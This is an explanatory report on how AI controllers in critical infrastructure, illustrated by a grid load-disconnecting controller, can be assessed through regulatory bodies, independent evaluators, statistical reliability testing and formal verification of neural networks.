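The European Union's July amendments created a temporary route to avoid delaying products. Notified bodies that already assess lifts, pressure equipment and similar products may also assess the AI in them, if their existing designation included a check of their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and can use one application for both laws where the product law allows it. This is a sensible stopgap for lifts, but it does not cover the load-disconnecting controller, because the EU's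 list of what notified bodies may assess still has no code for critical infrastructure.

### CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute

National AI testing institutes have staff whose job is to examine the most advanced models, which most accredited laboratories lack. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the federal framework for testing them before deployment. The framework is voluntary, so CAISSI cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

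The centre also lost much of its independence during 2026. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited several people as saying that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre had no permanent leader by then. The administration had dismissed a director within days of hiring them in April, and the successor had resigned after a few months.

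In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They said CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

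Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a position closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The news reports describe a new chain of command but give no example of an altered finding. The critics' fear is still hard to dismiss, because the halt in publication prevents outsiders from comparing the centre's conclusions with its evidence. Outsiders can't easily examine the rules it works under either. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents on the voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information.

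The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. The British institute still publishes its test results, and did so as recently as December 2026. But like CAISSI, it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. It is also part of a government department, so a future minister could probably stop its publications, much as the US administration reportedly stopped CAISSI's.

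The European Commission has the legal power that both institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its capacity is modest, though, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

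All three organisations concentrate on models. If a vendor built the load-disconnecting controller on a general-purpose model, an institute could examine how that model responds to corrupted inputs, but it would need grid engineers to help judge whether a wrong response could black out a city. A sector regulator could use the institute's findings as part of its own review, but only if it receives them, which is another reason why it matters who controls their publication.

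### Who pays, and who chooses the assessor

A company that needs a certificate usually selects and pays the assessor. Banks hired credit rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency would go to another, so the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. EU law makes this kind of shopping harder for AI, because notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused. But an assessor that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

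American legislators have become interested in a different kind of assessor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and bills as of October 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Lets organisations earn state designation as IVOs; nobody has to hire one |
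| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | Pilots up to five IVOs; companies that pass gain some evidence for use in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed | Would create a voluntary licence that the state can revoke |
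| Great American AI Act | Federal draft | Would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Would require assessments of very large frontier developers every six months |

Illinois is the only state on the list that has made an evaluation compulsory for a developer, and its law covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. None of these measures would oblige a grid operator to have a controller examined. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus and argue that IVOs should also examine AI as hospitals, utilities and other organisations use it. In their view, whether a system needs an IVO depends more on its setting than on the model inside. All of them are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluation, but their argument holds for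 the controller, because the same model could draft a utility's letters without needing inspection.

Their most useful proposal is a common fund. The law would require companies to pay fees into it, and an independent administrator would choose the IVO for each job and pay it from the fund. Companies would have no part in running the fund. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The IVOs could not sell advice on fixing the faults they find, much as US rules limit what financial auditors may sell to their clients.

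Industry can therefore fund evaluations under this scheme, provided that paying doesn't let companies choose their assessor. There is a precedent in medicine. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and they can't turn to a competing agency if the result is disappointing.

The proposed rules for reporting also suit infrastructure well. An IVO would record its plan before testing began and justify any later change. Its finding would cover a particular version of a system in a stated setting, so a vendor could not use a favourable report on the controller in one country to sell it in another where the grid is weaker. If the underlying model were updated, the system would need a new review. An IVO could also report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, because otherwise a company could avoid an unfavourable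 finding by withholding the data needed to support it.

The full scheme needs many institutions, most of which do not exist, including a body to designate IVOs, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority for disputes over access, and organisations to certify individual evaluators. Few people are qualified to do the evaluations, and many of them share employers, friends and ideas with people at the AI companies. Few have probably worked in a grid control room. Kalkar and colleagues accept that compliance with existing sector rules can sometimes be enough, and existing infrastructure regulators could take on several of these jobs.

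British finance has a simpler arrangement, in which the Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, at the firm's expense. An energy regulator with the same power could commission a review of an AI controller without hiring a permanent team of AI specialists. Under the British rules the firm sometimes appoints the expert, but an energy regulator would do better to make the appointment itself.

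### A trial of third-party assurance

The evaluator will need a procedure, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built and tried out a prototype of one at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They borrow a distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. Their assessor looks at an AI system's results and at how people designed, built and deployed it.

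The assessor starts with a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI through monitoring it in service. The chart covers managers, developers, operators, end users and the people the system affects. The assessor then interviews them with a set list of questions to find out whether they met their responsibilities. Next, the assessor grades the work and its results against a second chart, which describes good practice at each stage. Finally, the assessor writes a report with recommendations, using a standard template.

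The team tried this procedure on two real systems. One tags business documents in a large private company so that other software can process them, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the procedure works in different organisations and uncovers problems specific to each system. They also conclude that assessors need room to adapt it, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

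This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers applied their own procedure, and the outside experts judged how usable and effective it appeared. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. They don't try to show that a good process causes good results, which they treat as a widely accepted assumption.

Neither system controls physical equipment, and both produce everyday decisions that an assessor can look up and examine, whereas the controller would produce almost none. Interviews might still be very useful in evaluating it. An assessor who asked the vendor and the grid operator separately who had measured the speed of the circuit breakers could easily discover that each thought the other had, but no number of interviews could establish a failure rate of one in 10,000.

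### Information the operator does not hold

Suppose the vendor of the controller bought a model that an AI company had trained on measurements from dozens of grids, then adapted it to disconnect load. An assessor would want to know whether the training data included the historical blackouts that the vendor later used as tests. If it did, the model may simply have memorized the answers. The AI company knows what data it used, but the vendor may not, and the grid operator almost certainly doesn't.

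Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, about how a developer built a model, from downstream information, about what happens when an organisation uses it. Organisations that buy AI rarely have the upstream information. They have access to the downstream information in principle, but often nobody collects it. An assessor who deals only with the grid operator will therefore see the breakers and the solar panels but not the training data, and one who visits only the AI company will have the opposite problem.

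Contracts don't always solve this. Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier research on Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer to extract data from its own algorithmic system. The agency had legal duties to the state's auditor general, but when the auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible and complete information on time, which hampered later audits.

The EU's July amendments address part of the problem. The provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components or models must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. In the controller's case, the agreement is between the AI company and the vendor, and does not include the grid operator or any assessor the operator hires.

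A different rule applies if the operator changes a system's purpose. A grid operator might buy a forecasting tool and connect it to the breakers so that it disconnects load. The operator then becomes the provider, and the original supplier must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the tool fails, and give access for testing. But a supplier escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any careful supplier will include that condition in its standard terms, so the rule may rarely help.

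Kalkar and colleagues would go further and oblige developers to share upstream information directly with IVOs that assess systems in use. Confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, in which evaluators can read documents but not copy them, would protect trade secrets. If a company objected to a request, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. A direct duty seems necessary for infrastructure, because if access depended on a chain of private contracts, one buyer with little bargaining power could limit what evaluators see.

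### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026, a few outside evaluators obtained much better access to upstream information. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September, under public and political pressure, to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges in their laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

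OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is an improvement on earlier practice, when developers limited what evaluators could learn about a model and gave them very little time, according to research cited by Kalkar and colleagues. But it still depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but a bank examiner represents a regulator that can restrict the bank's business. METR can publish a damning report but has no power to delay a release. Kalkar and colleagues also describe tensions over publication and doubt that evaluators have enough time and information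 to reach strong findings. Anthropic has joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a commercial evaluation practice, whose independence will be hard to judge if it examines systems built on Anthropic's models.

In the controller example, an embedded evaluator could answer the question about historical blackouts in the training data, but would have no reason to ask it without knowing that somebody was about to connect the model to a grid. Kalkar and colleagues propose that when an assessment uses information from both parties, each should receive the findings about its own system. The grid operator would learn how the model behaves in its controller without seeing the AI company's secrets. Until a law provides for this, the operator has to ask the vendor, who may not know any more than the operator.

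## What test results and accuracy figures can show

Suppose an assessor has all the access it needs, and the vendor of the load-disconnecting controller provides test results from thousands of simulated disturbances. The controller saved the grid every time. The assessor can use a few lines of algebra to work out how strong a claim these results support about how often the controller will fail in service, but meeting the assumptions behind the algebra is much harder.

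### From clean tests to a failure rate

Let p be the probability that the controller fails on a demand. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the controller passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator's worry is a bad controller that passes by luck. It therefore picks n so that a controller right at the limit would get through only 5% of the time:

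(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The controller is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands (p = 0.0001), so it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula).

Engineers would say that such a run shows "with 95% confidence" that the failure rate is within the limit. This means that a controller with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in 95% or more of such runs. It does not mean that the controller tested has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

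If testers see one failure, the vendor can still support its claim with more tests. The probability of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, must then fall to 5%, which takes about 47,000 tests. With two failures, it takes about 63,000. The regulator should fix the rule in advance. If the vendor may stop at 30,000 tests if there are no failures and otherwise continue to 47,000, a controller exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

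The test can also reject controllers that meet the limit. One with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 demands would fail the 30,000-test run 19 times out of 20, and one with a tenth of that rate would still fail it about a quarter of the time.

Vendors more often report accuracy. A controller that is 99.9% accurate fails once in 1,000 demands, which is ten times too often. About 3,000 tests without a failure would be enough to support the 99.9% figure.

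Accuracy can also mislead if few of the test cases include a demand. Suppose the vendor scores the controller's decision in every hour of a year that contains one demand. Software that never disconnects anybody would be right in 8,759 of the 8,760 hours, an accuracy of almost 99.99%, but it would fail the only demand. An assessor should therefore ask for the results on demands separately from the rest.

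### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already classify failure rates like these using IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For each level, it sets one range of failure rates for functions needed no more than once a year, such as the controller's, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. The table also shows how much failure-free testing is needed for 95% confidence that a function meets the least strict failure rate in each range.

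| Level | Failures per demand (rare use) | Clean tests needed | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) | Clean hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 30 million |
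| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 300 million |

The controller's limit is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the highest level. A controller that handles 99.9% of demands correctly would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

A vendor that says its software was "built to SIL 4" may not have run 30,000 tests, because for software the standard mainly recommends working practices, which become stricter at each level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, but also accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what following a level's practices proves about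 the finished system. An assessor should treat such a label as information about how the engineers worked and ask for the failure data separately.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Some requirements are much stricter than the controller's. Rules for civil aircraft call for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

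Testing to that standard is infeasible because the 3/p rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed.

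Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another method. If someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for some time without failure, they should give it only even odds of running that long again without failure. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require watching the program run for a billion hours without failure.

Developers have tried to get around this by using their debugging records to extrapolate from how reliability improves as they remove faults. But frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total running time at the 130th failure was almost 12 times what it had been at the 40th, but the average time between failures had grown less than fourfold.

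The controller's limit works out at less than one failure in about 88 million hours but, unusually, testers can skip the years without demands and present one demand after another. At a minute per simulated demand, one computer would finish 30,000 tests in three weeks. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception, and calculated that testers could check even an aircraft-level target in 16 days if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second.

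They also warned that judging whether each answer was right often takes longer than running the test. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought faster computers had made huge test runs feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method of judging answers. For the controller, both depend on how closely the simulated grid mimics the real one.

Reliability requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of one in ten million demands. The figure for a later British reactor design was one in a billion, which would take three billion tests without a failure to demonstrate. They object when certifiers demand a figure that nobody can demonstrate and then accept weaker evidence as if it were a demonstration. In their view, society can decline to use a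 system that cannot be shown to meet its target, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict target, at least at first. The choice is a political decision about acceptable risk. They deny having set a universal limit on what evidence can support, although other writers often credit them with a limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Test miles and service miles

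The best-known use of the 3/p rule is for driverless cars. In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison with human drivers.

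Ten years later, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has driven almost exactly RAND's distance. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven in five US cities without a human driver. Waymo found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58.

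These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The figures come from the company itself, but an independent study of an earlier period also found a large reduction in crashes.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a perfect record would barely support the claim that the cars are no more deadly. If there was one death, regardless of fault, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The comparison is also rough because RAND's figure covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's cars drove only on urban roads the company had mapped in advance, according to analysts quoted by Quartz (2026).

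A regulator could not have had this evidence before launch, because Waymo collected most of it by carrying passengers. In 2020, after years of road tests, the company had driven a little over 20 million miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Even if nobody had died, that distance would have supported only an upper limit of about 15 deaths per 100 million miles, or 14 times the human rate. The public had to share the roads with the cars before anybody could know how safe they were. The injury record turned out well, but a regulator in 2020 could not have counted on that.

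### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/p rule assumes that testers draw their cases from the conditions the system will meet in use. A difference between the test cases and those conditions is called distribution shift, and Waymo's record in Austin may be an example. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, one of the four cities in the study, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

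Austin probably contributed few of the miles, so this could be partly chance, or Austin's human drivers may crash less. Whatever the cause, someone who applied the overall figure to Austin would have been wrong. A grid operator in a country with many solar panels would take the same risk by relying on a test record from a country with few.

Even a long record from real use can lack the event that matters most. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Their record before that day would have seemed to prove them reliable, but a one-hour outage equals twenty years of allowed downtime.

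The tests also have to be independent. A vendor might make 30,000 tests from 300 recorded disturbances by varying each one 100 ways. If all the variants of a disturbance pass or fail together, the vendor effectively has 300 tests, which support a limit of only one failure in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) offers a method for cases where one failure may change the chance of another. To use it, the assessor has to say how likely such dependence is, and a vendor will prefer a low figure.

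The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. If the vendor fixes a fault found in testing, the repaired controller is a new system and its count starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm this can do. Retraining a learned model is a bigger change than most repairs, since it can alter the model's response to any disturbance. Waymo has presumably updated its software many times, so only some of its 270 million miles were driven by the version now on the road.

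Finally, the rule counts all failures equally. A controller that acts slightly late and loses one region is scored the same as one that lets the whole country lose power. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deciding when to deploy AI agents, note that an overall accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors. A regulator can set a separate limit for the worst failures, but a stricter limit requires more tests. If the limit is one nationwide collapse per million demands, the vendor needs three million failure-free tests.

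### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a good average can hide unreliable behaviour in general-purpose models. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with four close variants of one task, and each model answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a group four times.

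The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of groups. Small differences between models on single tries became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

These figures also show that a model's errors are not independent. Gemini 4 Neon was right on 96.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 59% of groups, but it did so in 86%. Models tend to get the same question wrong repeatedly, so running the controller a hundred times on one disturbance would add little to running it a few times. Testing small variations of the disturbance is more informative. For each of the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answer had errors on only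 one of the four variants, so a vendor that tests one version of a disturbance could easily miss a failure in a slightly different one.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so their results make the models look worse than they would in ordinary work and don't measure failure rates in use. The people who tried the original question in each group were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models on single tries. The exam is also too small to support a claim like the controller's, because a perfect score on 544 independent questions would show only that a model fails less than once in about 180.

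More reasoning time made most models more consistent, especially on text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon got 63% of groups entirely right at its low reasoning setting and 80.5% at its high one. A controller that has two seconds to act would benefit little from this improvement, because it has little time for extra reasoning.

Installing two controllers from different vendors may not get a grid operator around this problem, because the controllers may not fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in 100 demands, both would fail together only once in 10,000, and 300 clean tests of each would be enough. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested for independence in conventional software. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

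Kelly and colleagues found something similar in AI models from three companies. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Two controllers may still be better than one, but an operator can't multiply their failure rates without evidence about how often they fail together.

### What prior knowledge can save

The best objection to the large amount of testing the 3/p rule requires is that assessors usually know something before testing begins, and the rule takes no account of it. They may have a proof that covers every input in some range, or the controller may have a simple backup that engineers can check by conventional means. Bayesian statistics combines such prior knowledge with test results. But the usual version requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and an assessor who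 invents one may make it too optimistic without noticing.

Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version. The assessor states only one belief: a probability θ that the true failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one least favourable to the system. When there are no failures in testing, this means assuming that the system either just meets the goal or is just worse than the limit p. The number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence is then approximately:

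n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues used a goal of one-hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as humans, rather than RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. For the controller, with a goal of one failure in a million demands, the formula gives about 7,500 tests without a failure if the assessor is 90% sure that it meets the goal, and about 52,000 if the assessor is 10% sure.

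The reduction in testing comes entirely from the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who starts out 95% sure that the controller meets the goal needs no tests. A regulator should therefore examine the reasons for that belief as closely as the test results.

A vendor's track record is rarely enough to justify confidence in a new controller. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying 90% confidence would take eight successes, each a similar controller with a known failure rate below one in a million. It's unlikely that any vendor has eight such controllers.

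A failure also increases the required mileage more under the cautious method. For a stricter target of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and with one death on record, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the assessor who was 90% sure would need 3.9 billion miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start would require 1.15 billion.

Assessors can also use the method to apply evidence from one place or software version to another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to start in a second city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the cars will be at least as safe there, the cars need 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, they need about 170 million, more than the first city required. A regulator could use this kind of calculation to decide how much retesting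 a controller needs after a software update.

Staged use also reduces the burden, because a system is given wider authority only as its record grows. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. A grid operator could first let the controller make decisions without carrying them out, while the conventional relays remain in charge. This would produce good evidence about false alarms, since every quiet hour tests for them. By the 3/p rule, one year without a false alarm supports an upper limit on the rate of three a year, and ten controllers with no false alarms in that year would lower the limit to about one every three years. The operator could then let the controller disconnect a few districts, with the relays as backup.

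Staging helps much less in showing whether a system meets the limit on failed demands. A driverless car builds a record quickly because it faces decisions that could cause a crash on every trip. Demands on grid controllers are much rarer, so a thousand grids with identical controllers would need at least thirty years to record 30,000 of them. The vendor would have replaced the software many times by then.

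## What a formal proof establishes

Thirty thousand tests without a failure support the claim that the load-disconnecting controller rarely fails. A formal proof instead supports the claim that no input in a stated range makes the controller break a stated rule, so nobody has to estimate how often the controller breaks it within that range. But the vendor needs a rule worth verifying and a network that current proof methods can handle.

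### A model, a specification and a derivation

A formal proof needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system. A neural network already consists of arithmetic, so its model is simply its weights and the operations that combine them. Sensors, circuit breakers and the grid itself need separate models, which are much less exact.

The proof also needs a specification, which gives a range of inputs and a rule for the outputs. For example, a specification might require the controller to disconnect at least 500 megawatts if the frequency is between 48 and 49 hertz and falling by more than 1 hertz per second.

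The derivation is the chain of steps from the model to the specification. Each step follows a fixed rule of logic or arithmetic, so a fairly short computer program can check the whole chain. People could not check it reliably, because a derivation about a neural network can contain millions of steps.

A formal proof rules out failures for every input in its range, so unlike a test result, it doesn't depend on how often each kind of input occurs. It still holds if the distribution of inputs shifts within that range, or if an attacker picks the worst input in it. The proof establishes nothing about inputs outside the range. For example, a proof of the rule above doesn't limit what the controller does at 47.9 hertz.

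Engineers use programs called verifiers to look for such proofs. A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or run out of time without finding either.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A very small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0 and 1. It calculates:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The inputs could be readings from two sensors that measure the same quantity, in which case y is the absolute difference between the readings. The function max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers call it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and many large networks use it too. The rule to prove is that y is always below 1.5.

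The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5.

The method hasn't found a violation either. No input gives y = 2, since h1 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and h2 is then 0. The bound is loose because the method treats h1 and h2 as if both could be large at once.

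Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is below x2, then h1 is 0 and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the rule holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound and, if it is too loose, branches into smaller cases and calculates a bound for each. It could also have split the inputs. Cutting both input ranges at 0.5 produces four smaller squares, and passing ranges through the network gives y at most 1 in each.

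A verification method is sound if it never "proves" a false rule. Passing ranges through the network is sound, because the true output always lies inside the calculated range. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Ranges alone are incomplete, since they could not settle a rule that is true. Adding branching makes the method complete for this network, because there are only a few cases and each is a simple linear problem. Soundness matters more to a regulator, because an unsound method can certify a dangerous controller, while an incomplete one wastes the vendor's time.

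Trying to prove a rule about the same network can reveal violations that tests miss. Suppose the rule is that y stays below 0.99. It is false, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 1. The inputs that break it lie in small regions at two corners of the square of possible inputs, and together these regions cover one ten-thousandth of its area. A thousand random tests would miss both regions about nine times in ten, while working through the two cases would find them. A sensible tester would also check the corners, but with 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and the worst input may not be at any of them.

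### Constraint solving and the ACAS Xu networks

Each ReLU in a network can double the number of cases a verifier must check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Earlier verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

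Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and either recommends a turn or indicates that there is no conflict. With 300 ReLUs, a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex writes the network and the opposite of the rule as one set of equations and inequalities. If the set has no solution, no input breaks the rule. Simplex, an old and fast algorithm, can solve the linear parts but not the ReLUs. Reluplex therefore lets the ReLUs temporarily hold wrong values, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when repair isn't enough. It can ignore many ReLUs.

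Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks they checked always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do when it is close and on a collision course.

The same networks are now a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In July 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question, often in a few seconds. They found proofs for 139 questions and, for the other 47, inputs that break the rule in networks that engineers had trained for aircraft. Finding such inputs before launch may be as valuable to a vendor as the proofs.

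### Bounds made of straight lines

The best current verifiers replace plain ranges with straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. In the small network, this means:

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x1 and x2 and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the original rule without branching, because the lines preserve the fact that h1 shrinks as h2 grows.

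A verifier called CROWN introduced bounds of this kind, and its successors added the refinements that gave the family its name, alpha-beta-CROWN. Alpha stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above max(0, z), so the verifier can use any slope in that range. A slope of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2 shows only that y is at least −1, while using the same slope for both gives the exact answer, that y is at least 0. In a large network, the verifier searches for good slopes automatically. Beta stands for multipliers that bring the conditions of each branch, such as "x1 is at least x2", into the calculation of the lines. A further extension handles squares, sines and other curves, which appear in power flow equations.

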